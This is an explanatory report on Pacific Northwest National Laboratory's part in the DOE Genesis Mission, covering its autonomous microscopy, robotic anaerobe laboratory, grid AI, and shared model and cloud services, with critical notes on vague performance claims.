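# Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's Projects in the Genesis Mission

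## The Genesis Mission, the laboratory and the February 2026 announcement

The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy (DOE) programme to link artificial intelligence, supercomputers, scientific data and laboratory instruments, with the aim of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade. President Donald Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. All 17 DOE national laboratories take part. One of them, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Richland, Washington, announced in February 2026 that it was working on three of the mission's projects, on biotechnology, the electric grid and the materials in nuclear weapons.

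### A government laboratory with a private operator

DOE's national laboratories are for research that is hard to do at a university or company because of its scale, the equipment it needs or the number of disciplines it crosses. Most of them are federally funded research and development centres, which the government funds and a university, another non-profit organisation or a company runs. DOE has 16 of the 39 such centres, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*.

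The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. The government wanted to control the production of bomb material but needed scientists and engineers from universities and industry, so it owned the plants and hired contractors to operate them. The Department of Energy still runs most of its laboratories this way, according to its *2024 Corporate Overview* (2024). A long relationship with one agency should also help a centre recruit and keep specialists, though the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) treats this benefit as presumed.

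Battelle Memorial Institute, a not-for-profit research organisation, is PNNL's contractor. It manages the staff, buildings and research programmes and appoints the director. Battelle chose the current director, Deborah Gracio, after a national search, according to its *Deborah Gracio Selected to Lead Pacific Northwest National Laboratory*. The Department of Energy (DOE) reimburses Battelle's costs and pays a fee that depends on performance. DOE's *Contract Management* page dates the original award to 30 December 1964 and describes every extension since then as non-competitive. HigherGov, a service that tracks federal contracts, now lists 30 September 2027 as the contract's potential end date.

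In early 1943, the government took over the land of about 1,500 people along the Columbia River, where the Army Corps of Engineers and DuPont built the Hanford Site to make plutonium on an industrial scale. Reactors irradiated uranium fuel, and chemical plants dissolved the fuel to extract tiny amounts of plutonium. The plutonium went to Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists built the first atomic weapons. By 1944, the former farming village of Richland housed 12,000 atomic workers and their families, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*.

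General Electric ran Hanford for the Atomic Energy Commission, which by the early 1960s had begun to worry that the region depended on one product. The commission decided to split the work among several contractors and require each to invest in the local economy. Battelle bid for the research part, the Hanford Laboratories. PNNL's *Origins of the Richland Campus* recounts that Battelle offered to pay for new buildings if it could also use the laboratories for research unconnected with Hanford. Battelle took over on 4 January 1965, and more than 2,200 former General Electric employees came with the laboratories, according to an archived PNNL timeline. PNNL therefore gives 1965 as its founding year but traces its experience with uranium and plutonium to the Manhattan Project. One of its three Genesis projects draws directly on that experience.

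PNNL now has 6,043 staff and spends $1.66 billion a year. It says its scientific strengths are chemistry, data analytics and Earth science, and that it develops technology for energy resilience and national security. PNNL's *Our History* lists airport security scanners among the lab's inventions. DOE's Office of Science is the main sponsor, but PNNL also works for other parts of the department, including the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for US nuclear weapons.

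### The executive order and the aim of doubling

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Its main practical requirement is a shared system, the American Science and Security Platform, in which DOE must combine supercomputers and secure cloud computing, AI models, simulation software, scientific data from public and private sources, and equipment for AI-guided experiments and manufacturing.

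Deadlines run from the day of signing. DOE had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific and technical challenges for the mission, 90 days to identify the computing it could use and 120 days to choose the first data and models. Within 240 days it had to review which federal laboratories had robots that could run AI-directed experiments. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, it had to try to show a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. Energy Secretary Chris Wright put Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, in charge. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, coordinates the other agencies.

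The order provided no funding, as McKenzie (2025) pointed out the next day in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*. A year later, Gil was still rejecting reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

The order also does not contain the aim of doubling scientific productivity. That comes from DOE's announcement of the same day, which appears in full in PNNL's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). In it, DOE promised to double "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering" within ten years. In February 2026 it applied the same promise to "research and development", and Kratsios spoke of doubling "the pace of discovery". These are different quantities. A laboratory that runs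 twice as many experiments per dollar has doubled one kind of productivity, but it will not necessarily discover twice as much. DOE named no baseline year or unit of measurement in either announcement. The order requires the energy secretary to report every year on measurable advances, publications and prototypes, but it does not specify which measure has to double.

### The 26 challenges

DOE published its list of 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, 80 days after the order. *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* gives each challenge a page covering the problem, the proposed use of AI, the reasons DOE is suited to the work and the expected benefit. DOE did not group the challenges, but they fall roughly into the following subjects.

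| Field | Number | Challenges, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and infrastructure | 7 | Cheaper and faster nuclear power; fusion; the electric grid; data centres; buildings; forecasting water for energy; underground energy sources |
| Industry | 4 | Manufacturing; biotechnology; critical minerals; microelectronics |
| Basic science and research methods | 6 | Quantum algorithms; quantum devices; autonomous laboratories; materials designed for a given function; particle accelerators; a joint analysis of physics from quarks to the cosmos |
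| Nuclear weapons, nuclear security and cleanup | 9 | Materials for the deterrent; joining weapons design to production; faster and safer production; historic nuclear data; capacity of nuclear research facilities; response to nuclear threats; safeguards against proliferation; tracing nuclear material to its source; cleanup of radioactive waste |

More than a third of the list is therefore nuclear work outside power generation, a larger share than the usual talk of faster scientific discovery suggests. DOE names PNNL under biotechnology. There it cites the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory, a research facility on the Richland campus that outside scientists can apply to use, as one reason it can take on the problem.

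Some challenges have numerical targets. For the grid, DOE's list sets a goal of making decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%. The accompanying press release, *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), gives the same improvement as "up to 10 percent", which makes 10% the maximum rather than the minimum.

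The order requires a yearly review of the list of challenges. By November 2026 the list had grown to 33, with 20 federal agencies taking part, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). DOE now writes "Super Intelligence (SI)" in many places where it wrote "AI" in February, but the new label does not by itself mean the technology is different.

### Five terms

Both the order and PNNL's announcement use a few AI terms that ordinary speech blurs.

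A *foundation model* is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many specific tasks. For example, the language model behind a chatbot can both translate a menu and find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula. Developers train scientific versions on data such as gene sequences or power grid measurements.

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps, using software tools or instruments, to reach a goal. For example, an agent asked to rebook a cancelled flight for under $300 decides for itself which airlines to search and what to do if the first choice sells out.

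*Automation* means that machines carry out steps people have set, like a washing machine running its cycle. *Autonomy* means that the system also chooses the next step based on the results. A driverless taxi that takes another street when it meets a closed road has some autonomy. In a *closed loop*, the results of one experiment decide the next without a person in between. A thermostat works in a similar way when it reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and then takes another reading.

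Automation and autonomy can look the same to someone watching a laboratory at work. For example, a biologist might enter 300 combinations of temperature and acidity into a robot, which then grows a microbe under each one overnight, measures the growth and stores the readings without anyone's help. This is automation, because the biologist decided every step before the robot started.

Suppose that software reads the 300 results, drops the temperatures at which nothing grew and picks the next 300 combinations, most of them close to the best growth so far and a few in ranges that nobody has tried. The arm and the plates are the same, but the system is now autonomous because the software chose the second list. If the biologist must approve that list before the robot may begin, the software still chooses the experiments, but the loop is no longer closed. Even without an approval step, the system's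 autonomy is limited to choosing experiments, because people set the research goal and the range of conditions the robot may try.

PNNL already has a small autonomous system for chemical separations. The Department of Energy (DOE) describes it on its current page about the challenges as a closed loop in which AI agents plan and assess separations, learn from the results and look for better conditions. It has recovered high-purity magnesium from produced water, the brine that comes up with oil and gas, and samarium from used-magnet material. DOE expects such systems to cut the search for a good separation method from months or years to days.

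### What PNNL announced on 17 February

Five days after DOE published its list, PNNL (2026) issued a news release titled *PNNL Powers Biotechnology, Grid Operations, Nuclear Science Through Genesis AI for Science Mission*, which highlighted three projects as examples of the laboratory's part in the programme.

The biology project is the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL), a network of four national laboratories that will give scientists access to shared robots, automated experiments and data analysis. PNNL's contribution includes a new robotic laboratory for microbes that grow without oxygen. Chris Oehmen, a technical lead, said the goal is a platform that can combine data from different instruments and recommend the next experiments.

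The grid project is meant to produce an AI platform for the people who plan and operate the US power system. The laboratories intend to train its model on grid control data, records of past disturbances and stress tests, and then have grid operators try it for planning, forecasting and making decisions.

The third project, Autonomous Characterization of Materials Across Scales (ACMAS), applies agents to scanning electron microscopes, which form images of a surface with a beam of electrons. The system is meant to image a sample of nuclear material, analyse the image, use the analysis to choose what to image next and repeat the cycle with little or no human help. If it works as PNNL describes, it will be a strictly closed loop. The work supports the NNSA's effort to modernise the weapons stockpile, because materials made by new manufacturing methods must be shown to behave like the old ones.

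PNNL did not tie these projects to specific challenges on DOE's list of 26. The likely matches are OPAL with biotechnology and autonomous laboratories, the grid platform with the grid challenge, and ACMAS with materials for the deterrent.

PNNL's responsibility differs a good deal from one project to the next.

| Project | Subject | PNNL's role | Other laboratories in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACMAS | Automated microscopy of nuclear materials | Lead | None named |
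| OPAL | Robotic, AI-guided biology | Co-lead (the network is "led in part by PNNL") | Partners in the four-laboratory network |
| Grid platform | AI for planning and operating the power grid | Core technical contributor | National Laboratory of the Rockies (lead); Argonne and Oak Ridge (co-leads) |

PNNL's role differs across the three rows, although all are called "projects" and the headline gives them equal weight. PNNL is responsible for the plan and the result in ACMAS, and it shares the direction of OPAL with others. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, leads the grid platform with two other laboratories as co-leads. PNNL is one of six supporting laboratories, so it would be wrong to call the work of all nine PNNL's. The laboratory's current web page, PNNL's *Genesis Mission*, says PNNL is "leading and participating in" work on five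 subjects but doesn't specify which ones it leads. PNNL also has roles in two shared services that the projects depend on, the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) and the American Science Cloud (AmSC).

The February document is a press release that quotes only PNNL employees. PNNL was describing its own sponsor's flagship programme, and most of the work was still to come. Even so, the laboratory is unlikely to misstate publicly who leads a project it shares with eight other laboratories, or whether the robotic microbe laboratory exists. Its claims about performance are less certain because they are mostly forecasts.

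In the release, Aaron Luttman, a senior adviser to ACMAS, gave both a record of past work and a target. He said that PNNL had been able to process fewer than ten samples of one of its most important uranium alloys over the previous three years, and that by the end of the project it would analyse ten every three months. This implies a rise from fewer than about 3.3 samples a year to 40, or more than twelvefold. That would be a very large gain, but it is closer to one order of magnitude than to the "orders-of-magnitude" increase that Luttman said the stockpile needs.

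PNNL wrote that the mission's combined instruments, robots and AI should compress years of work into "months, weeks or even hours", but it did not tie that range to a particular experiment, so the claim cannot be checked. The three hours in the grid passage are a deadline that operators can face today when they review market data, and PNNL did not estimate how much time AI would save them. It gave no performance figure for OPAL, and it still described the grid platform as "proposed".

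## The shared AI models and computing PNNL helps to run

A scientist who wants to use AI in an experiment needs prepared data, a suitable model, computing time and permission to use all three. DOE funds two shared programmes so that each Genesis project does not have to arrange these itself. The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) develops scientific AI models and the tools for building them. The American Science Cloud (AmSC) gives scientists access to those models, along with data and computers. PNNL staff hold senior posts in both programmes, but the laboratory leads neither.

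In December 2025, DOE announced $30 million for ModCon, which Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago leads, and $40 million across four laboratories for AmSC, Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. The ModCon figure was provisional, because DOE wrote in its award notice that selection only began negotiations and did not commit the department to provide the money.

### How ModCon divides its work

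ModCon has two layers. Sixteen "seed" model teams each work on one subject, such as fusion, particle accelerators or the power grid, according to the Department of Energy's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026). A central staff builds what all the teams need, and its four groups handle baseline AI research, scientific workflows, data standards, and partnerships and intellectual property.

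The baseline group does most of the technical work. It is writing a common framework for running thousands of agents at once, software that turns raw measurements into training data, and a system that detects when a model's predictions have drifted from new results and retrains the model. In one scaling test, the group ran 1.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) through a language model in 35 minutes on 2,048 nodes of Aurora, Argonne's supercomputer. The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026) gives that number without a comparison, so the figure is evidence of capacity but not strong evidence of the quality of the science.

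The workflow group collects "cards", structured descriptions of a model or agent's purpose, inputs, limits and safety concerns. It had more than 330 by April 2026. The group and PNNL have also developed a search tool, the AI Discovery Engine. A scientist describes a problem in ordinary language, and the tool proposes a combination of existing DOE and NNSA models and agents.

When one of these tools is ready, ModCon hands it to AmSC, which runs it as a supported service and handles logins, data and computing. The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* calls ModCon the "capability layer" and AmSC the platform that delivers it.

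### PNNL's posts

PNNL lists five people in leadership roles across the two programmes.

| Person | Post | Area of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Court Corley | Deputy director and co-principal investigator, ModCon | The whole consortium, under director Rick Stevens of Argonne |
| Nathan Hodas | Co-leader of baseline AI research, ModCon | Shared methods and tools for the model teams |
| Dave Florey | AmSC integration liaison, ModCon | Fitting ModCon's tools to the platform |
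| Roger Cass | Leader of commercial cloud integration, AmSC | Connecting cloud companies' services to the platform |
| Robert Rallo | Principal investigator for commercial cloud integration, AmSC | PNNL's part of that work |

DOE publishes each team's duties but not which decisions its leader can make alone. The duties still give a fair idea of the scope of each leader's role. Corley's is the broadest, since he shares responsibility for the consortium with Stevens.

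Hodas runs the baseline group with Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They direct how the group builds its tools, but the other three groups set many of the requirements. Hodas is also working with Neil Getty of Argonne on standard methods for scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's performance will change with its size, training data and the computing used to train it. A team with a fixed amount of supercomputer time can use such a formula to decide in advance whether to use a larger model or more data.

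Hodas also leads ModCon's work on safety and security. His team is building agents that inspect new models. One agent reads a model's code, documentation and weights (the numbers it learned in training) and compiles a dossier. Others estimate how uncertain the model's answers are, attack it to find weaknesses, defend it, and try to explain how it reaches its results. The model's developers receive a report with suggested actions. DOE does not say the team can stop a model's release, so its role looks advisory. DOE says the aim is safeguards that "guarantee safety and security". That is too strong, because tests like these cannot prove that a model has no remaining faults.

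Cass shares his post with Jack Deslippe of Berkeley Lab (American Science Cloud, 2026). Their team designs a single interface for commercial cloud services that matches the one DOE's own facilities use, so that a program can send work to either in much the same way. By January 2026, AmSC had connected Amazon's cloud. Cass and Deslippe therefore have a large say in how scientists access commercial clouds, though a separate product management team decides which features matter most, according to AmSC's first public webinar (American Science Cloud, 2025). Their role may matter more now that companies have put $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits into the mission (Wilkinson, 2026).

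AmSC lists Rallo as the contact for "C3", PNNL's contribution to the platform. "C3" probably stands for the laboratory's Center for Continuum Computing. Neeraj Kumar, another PNNL scientist, seems to have replaced Florey recently, since DOE's charts from April and May 2026 list Kumar as coordinating with AmSC.

### What the platform does

DOE's 17 laboratories and 28 user facilities share a fast network but have dozens of login systems and interfaces, according to Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026). The American Science Cloud (AmSC) leaves the computers where they are and connects them through a common identity system and programming interface. Work began on 1 October 2025, with a plan to produce a first usable version within 12 months.

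Five model teams tried the system in January 2026 and had trouble with logins, the data catalogue and the programming interface, according to a presentation by the Department of Energy (2026). More than 180 people attended a similar event in April, which included live demonstrations on several supercomputers.

*Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of the services. It was written by eight scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Tennessee lab that leads AmSC, and describes five services they used in a 40-day experiment on plants and nickel.

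AmSC operates a cloud cluster for programs that have to run all the time, such as an AI assistant that biologists can question at any hour. Supercomputers suit these programs badly because they take jobs from a queue and end each one after a set period. The cluster uses Kubernetes, software that spreads programs over many machines and restarts them if they fail. A project can run its assistant there without negotiating for a server, and the assistant can reach the other services without separate credentials for each.

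**A catalogue of model versions** stores each version under its own label. Scientists often train a model on one machine and need it on another, and they can lose track of which version is where after copying it a few times. At Oak Ridge, the agent on the supercomputer downloads a model from the catalogue only if it finds no local copy. The agent records the version either way, so scientists can later find out which weights produced a result.

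**A single gateway to language models.** The Model Access Gateway (MAG) centrally manages the accounts, keys and spending limits that each project would otherwise need with AI companies. It also lets a project switch to another language model without rewriting its agent. Since every request passes through the gateway, it is a convenient place to log the agent's requests and the model's responses. If the gateway goes down, all the agents that depend on it stop working. In the Oak Ridge system, the routine image analysis would continue because it does not use a language model.

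The plant images went to Frontier, Oak Ridge's supercomputer, where most outsiders have no account. The project therefore publishes its finished data in a "lakehouse", which stores large files cheaply and lets users search them like database tables. The assistant answers most questions from there and never has to log in to Frontier. AmSC keeps a separate catalogue of datasets, which lists where each laboratory holds its data and how to get access.

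**Flowcept software records every step an agent takes.** The record covers the agent's decisions, its exchanges with language models, the code it wrote, what happened when the code ran, and the hardware involved. Scientists need this record because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again, so they cannot always check a result by rerunning the agent. Recording added less than 1% to the running time at Oak Ridge, which is a good reason to leave it on permanently. Scientists can also ask the system to check a report against the record. Rosendo and colleagues warn that a model reviewing its own output can miss errors, so an expert still has to judge the conclusions.

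### What was unfinished in September 2026

Two of the five services were incomplete when Rosendo and colleagues published their account in September. Flowcept worked for the plant project, but AmSC had not yet made it a standard service that other projects would get automatically. The lakehouse also needed more integration before other projects could use it on the same terms.

Several American Science Cloud (AmSC) services are restricted or unfinished, according to AmSC's own pages. The data lakehouse and data catalog are open only to "early users", with first versions planned for 1 October 2026, according to *Data Lakehouse* and *Data Catalog*. *Model Management/ML Ops* lists the same restriction for the model catalogue. The model gateway offers a chat service and a basic tool for building agents, but *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* describes agentic workflows, data discovery and model evaluations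 as "planned but not yet active". AmSC's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists those three functions as if they already worked, but the gateway's page is more specific and probably more reliable.

Access is also limited. The mission's first funding round gives 342 organisations access to the platform, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). However, AmSC admits only teams that have a Phase I award, a small grant for a short trial of an idea, and that it has approved for the gateway. The 342 are therefore better understood as organisations that can gain access than as active users.

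Some work stays outside the platform by design. The plant project moved its images with Globus, an established file-transfer service, and used an Oak Ridge service to carry messages between the agent in the cloud and the agent on Frontier. It used other software from the research community to run the Frontier agent and spread its work over many processors. Rosendo and colleagues argue that a central service would have to handle each facility's security perimeter and transfer rules separately. In January, AmSC did plan a transfer service of its own, but its prototype also used Globus underneath.

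The Oak Ridge account is good evidence that the services can work together, but weaker evidence that another laboratory could easily adopt them, because the greenhouse, the supercomputer and the account's authors are all at the same laboratory. The account lists trials across several laboratories as future work.

### Minerals, chips, quantum algorithms and chemistry code

PNNL contributes to six of ModCon's seed projects, including FAMOUS, which builds models of biological data, and the power grid model. Argonne scientists lead the other four, and PNNL has a task in each.

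The critical minerals project, CM²US, aims to model the supply of materials such as lithium and rare earths from the mine to the finished product. PNNL is extending its Global Change Analysis Model, which simulates how energy, the economy, land, water and climate affect one another, to cover every stage of this supply chain. Other laboratories are building AI models of the same chain, and the team will use PNNL's simulation as the benchmark for comparing them. Because the benchmark is itself a model, the team won't be able to tell from a disagreement alone whether the benchmark or the AI model is wrong.

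In the chip project, PNNL is trying to let scientists who are not hardware engineers design their own processors. Its existing SODA system generates hardware designs from software. PNNL is now building agents that use MLIR, a toolkit for translating programs from one form to another, to connect a scientist's requirements to SODA. The chips would sit next to an instrument and process its data there. If most of a detector's readings are empty, for example, the chip could discard those before they reach the network.

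The quantum project aims to find algorithms that give more than a quadratic speedup. For example, to find one entry in an unsorted list of a million, an ordinary computer needs about 500,000 checks on average, while the best quantum method, which gives a quadratic speedup, needs about 800 steps. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better on a list with no structure, so any larger speedup has to come from problems with structure. PNNL's task is to use language models and other generative AI to develop new algorithms for searching and handling quantum data, along with systems to verify them. Verification is important because a language model can easily produce a plausible algorithm that does not work.

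PNNL's fourth task is about software for computational chemistry, which predicts how molecules behave. DOE has decades of such code, including NWChem, which PNNL developed, and much of it needs rewriting to run well on graphics processors. PNNL wants to build agents that learn from the old code, from records of how compilers translated it and from measurements of its speed. The agents would then write new versions, make them faster and check that their results are still correct. PNNL has published aims for all four tasks but no results.

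PNNL also takes part in a separate DOE award on "nuclear quantum effects", with Niri Govind as its contact. "Nuclear" here refers to the nuclei of atoms, not to nuclear energy or weapons. Chemistry programs usually apply quantum mechanics to electrons but classical physics to nuclei. That is a poor approximation for light nuclei such as hydrogen's, which can pass through energy barriers they lack the energy to get over. The award funds methods that include these effects, and PNNL expects them to improve predictions of how molecules and materials behave after absorbing energy.

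### ARCADIA, PNNL's own platform

PNNL's own computing is scattered across more than 500 environments, each with different staff, procedures and security classifications, Scott Godwin, director of the Center for Continuum Computing, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a 'Storming Phase' Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). The laboratory's Center for Robotics and Autonomy is building a common system for experiments, called ARCADIA (Agentic Robotics and Curated AI Data for Intelligent Autonomy), so that each research group does not have to assemble its own.

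In ARCADIA's full design, a researcher starts by describing an idea in ordinary language. One kind of agent turns the idea into an experimental design that suits the available instruments and materials, and another translates that design into instructions for robots that handle liquids and move samples. A third can adjust conditions, such as bioreactor settings, while the experiment runs. A fourth interprets the results and uses them to plan the next round. The data and the experiment's history go into a lakehouse. PNNL describes much of this in the future tense and calls ARCADIA an "emerging capability".

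A component called SciLink controls how much freedom the agents have, through three settings. In "co-pilot", a researcher approves the agents' actions. In "autopilot", the system handles routine steps and refers important decisions to a person. In "autonomous", the agents decide whether a result is good enough to proceed, within a workflow that people have defined. Separate agents review results and challenge assumptions at every setting, but only "autonomous" allows a true closed loop. In its August news release, PNNL (2026) promised checkpoints at which scientists confirm an agent's actions or conclusions before work proceeds, which would break the loop if they occurred in every cycle.

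In PNNL's Autonomy Studio, engineers test robots alongside digital twins, virtual copies of the equipment, before they install anything in a working laboratory. Another facility, MIRAL, mixes and tests electrolytes, the liquids that carry charge in batteries. PNNL says MIRAL can finish in a day tasks that used to take weeks or months.

The centre's director, Bob Runkle, has set a much larger goal: "autonomy will touch every experiment in five years", which means by August 2031. He said this might be "a very small touch or a firm grasp", so an experiment in which software only chose the order of the samples might count. PNNL has not said what share of its experiments would qualify today, which will make progress hard to judge. It is spending more than $5 million a year of its own money on the effort. Since $5 million is only about 0.3% of the laboratory's annual spending, individual research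 programmes will probably have to find much of the money for their own robots.

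## Robotic experiments on microbes that live without oxygen

Many microbes, called anaerobes, live in places without oxygen, such as sediment, waterlogged soil and the human gut. Air kills many of them. Sewage works already use anaerobes to turn sludge into biogas. PNNL hopes other anaerobes can make fuels and chemicals, extract metals from rock and help manage nuclear waste. Douglas Mans, who heads Earth and biological sciences at the laboratory, also wants to find microbes that convert carbon dioxide or sulfur into useful materials, according to Visick (2025) in *AI takes center stage in PNNL's new biotech lab*.

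Anaerobes are slow to study by hand because biologists have to keep air out at every step. One person usually prepares each culture and takes each sample through gloves built into the wall of a sealed box. Biologists often grow and measure the microbes in separate rooms or even separate laboratories, and oxygen can get in during each transfer.

Biologists know far more about microbes' genes than about their behaviour, and not only for anaerobes. By 2021 they had found 154 million distinct proteins in bacterial genomes. They had inferred the functions of 121 million of these only from a resemblance to known proteins, according to Baker and Mans (2021) in *EMSL Science Drivers and Scope Workshop*. That is 79% of the total, although Baker and Mans say almost 70%. They cite an estimate that as few as 14% of such inferences may be accurate. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied bacterium, 37% of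 the genome had no assigned function. Closing this gap requires phenotyping, or measuring an organism's observable traits, such as its growth rate, under set conditions.

### AMP2

The Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2) is PNNL's robotic laboratory for this work. It has 18 instruments inside a sealed, oxygen-free chamber and occupies 1,800 square feet of PNNL's Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL). Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, built it under a $4.66 million contract, which the company announced in *Accelerating Microbial Research for the Bioeconomy with the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory* (2025).

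The system is made of 14 carts that snap together. *Ginkgo Joins Genesis Project to Build a $47 Million Autonomous Robot Lab* (Soufi, 2025) describes a standard cart as a combination of a piece of laboratory equipment, a six-jointed robot arm and a length of magnetic track. The arm loads and unloads the equipment, and the track carries samples to the next cart. EMSL can therefore add an instrument without redesigning the rest of the system.

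Energy Secretary Chris Wright commissioned AMP2 on 4 December 2025, and it began operating in January 2026. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Breakthrough AI-Driven Biotechnology Platform at PNNL* (2025), Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, presented AMP2 and its planned successor as first steps of the Genesis Mission. Plans for both predate the mission. Ginkgo announced the AMP2 contract almost four months before the executive order, and Mans had proposed a large autonomous laboratory to EMSL in 2019. The mission supplied AMP2's first projects, but the laboratory would probably have been built without it.

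Suppose a biologist wants to use AMP2 to test whether an extra gene helps an anaerobic bacterium tolerate acid. EMSL's *Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2)* lists all the steps below among the platform's functions, though a real experiment might use them in another order.

1. **Adding the gene.** An instrument gives a mixture of cells and DNA a brief electric pulse. The pulse opens pores in the cells' membranes, and some of the DNA gets in.
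2. **Filling the plate.** A liquid-handling robot puts growth medium into a plate of small wells, with a different acidity in each group of wells, and adds the cells.
3. **Growing the cells.** The track takes the plate to an incubator. AMP2 can incubate up to 14 deep-well plates, which would be 1,344 cultures at once if each plate has the common 96 wells.
4. **Measuring growth.** An arm moves the plate to an instrument that shines light through each well. Cloudier liquid blocks more light and contains more cells. Other instruments can measure glowing markers, examine cells one at a time or separate the chemicals the microbes have made.
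5. **Picking the best.** The robot takes liquid from the wells that grew well in acid and uses it to start a new plate.

Software tracks the plate throughout and exports the readings to a data system. EMSL intends to publish datasets from that system. The biologist can start the experiment remotely and never has to reach into the chamber. PNNL also has mass spectrometers elsewhere that can identify, in bulk, the proteins the modified cells produce.

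Through fiscal year 2026, AMP2 was reserved for projects that further the Genesis Mission. Other researchers can compete for time in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, according to EMSL's *Revolutionizing the American Bioeconomy Through AMP2* (2025). EMSL also calls AMP2 the world's largest automated system for anaerobic experiments. Rickey, in *Department of Energy, PNNL Partner to Power the Nation's Bioeconomy*, more cautiously reports a similar claim as something PNNL scientists believe.

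Estimates of the time saved vary widely. The Department of Energy promised results in "days and weeks instead of years". Mans spoke of days instead of weeks, months or years, and Rickey wrote that automation and AI let laboratories do in minutes what used to take days or weeks. None of them named an experiment that had been timed both with and without automation. Automation probably saves less time on steps limited by how fast microbes divide than on steps such as filling plates, which a robot can do all night.

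### The larger laboratory, M2PC

AMP2 is a prototype for the Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC), an extension to EMSL with more than 100 connected instruments. As of December 2025, PNNL planned for M2PC to cover 32,000 square feet and open by 2030. Ginkgo has a $47 million contract for M2PC, which is to have 97 of the company's robotic carts.

Leaders of DOE, PNNL and EMSL broke ground on the facility on 20 October 2026, according to EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)*. EMSL now gives its area as 30,800 square feet and expects to admit users in fiscal 2029, which runs from October 2028 to September 2029. Researchers will not pay for access, according to Stiffler (2026) in *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access*, but they will have to win a place through EMSL's competitive calls for proposals.

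The $47 million does not appear to include the building. The construction-tender service ConstructConnect lists a separate design-and-build contract with a maximum price of $30 million. Battelle, PNNL's contractor, wanted to move in by 11 May 2028, which would leave about 5 to 17 months to install and test the instruments before users arrive. AMP2 took about five months from the announcement of its contract to its first operations. It had fewer than a fifth as many instruments, so five months looks tight for the new facility.

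EMSL wants M2PC to discover what microbes' genes do as fast as sequencing machines can read them. In 2021, researchers were adding about 3.2 million protein sequences to global databases every month. A laboratory that ran 10,000 experiments a day, each on one protein, would test only about 300,000 proteins a month. M2PC could therefore keep up only if AI models trained on its data can correctly predict the functions of untested proteins.

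### What AMP2 does and what people still do

Biologists often describe this kind of research as a design-build-test-learn loop. They design an experiment, build the organism or system it needs, test it, and use what they learn to design the next experiment. EMSL says AMP2 has the devices to complete the loop for many experiments, but people must still do some work at each step.

| Step | What AMP2 can do | What people still do |
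|---|---|---|
| Design | Let AI choose the next growing conditions | Choose the question, the organism and the limits of the search |
| Build | Insert DNA into cells and grow them | Supply the starting microbes and the DNA |
| Test | Prepare, incubate and measure the cultures | Restock, maintain and repair the equipment |
| Learn | Let AI analyse readings and adjust the plan | Decide whether the result makes biological sense |

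Mans said scientists can use AMP2 for plain automation, approve each change the AI proposes, or let it run in a closed loop until a point they set. In all three cases, automation engineers are present to run and maintain the machines.

AMP2's robots are working, but there is less evidence that the system has worked autonomously. At the launch, Rickey wrote about the AI analysis in the future tense, and PNNL called the system "autonomous-capable". PNNL's *Decoding the Language of Plants and Microbes Using AI* (April 2026) again discussed autonomy but did not describe AMP2 completing several cycles by itself.

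People also have to turn written laboratory procedures into instructions for robots. A biologist can follow "mix gently until dissolved", but a robot needs a speed, a duration and a way to detect when the powder has dissolved. One of PNNL's DOE awards, with Scott Baker as its contact, funds language models that do this translation. The models could save a lot of work, although an incorrect speed in a model's output could ruin a whole plate of cultures.

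In a second, broader award, the Autonomous Experimentation Toolbox, Soumya Vasisht's team is combining robotics, AI decision-making and plug-and-play connections between instruments into a system that researchers in other fields can use. The toolbox overlaps in purpose with ARCADIA, PNNL's common platform for automated experiments. Jay Bardhan is the contact for a third award, which uses automated experiments to link a soil bacterium's genes to its behaviour and so improve models for extracting critical materials. PNNL has published only the aims of these three awards on its project page.

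### How BacterAI chooses experiments

PNNL's most detailed account of a learning loop involves a different set of machines and BacterAI, an open-source program that Paul Jensen's group at the University of Michigan created and two PNNL scientists have adapted.

Jensen's group wanted to know which amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, two species of mouth bacteria need to grow. Each of the 20 amino acids could be present or absent, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible diets. BacterAI started with no data on either species. Each day it chose hundreds of diets, and robots grew the bacteria on them. The program used the results to update its predictions and chose the next diets the following morning, favouring those likely to be most informative.

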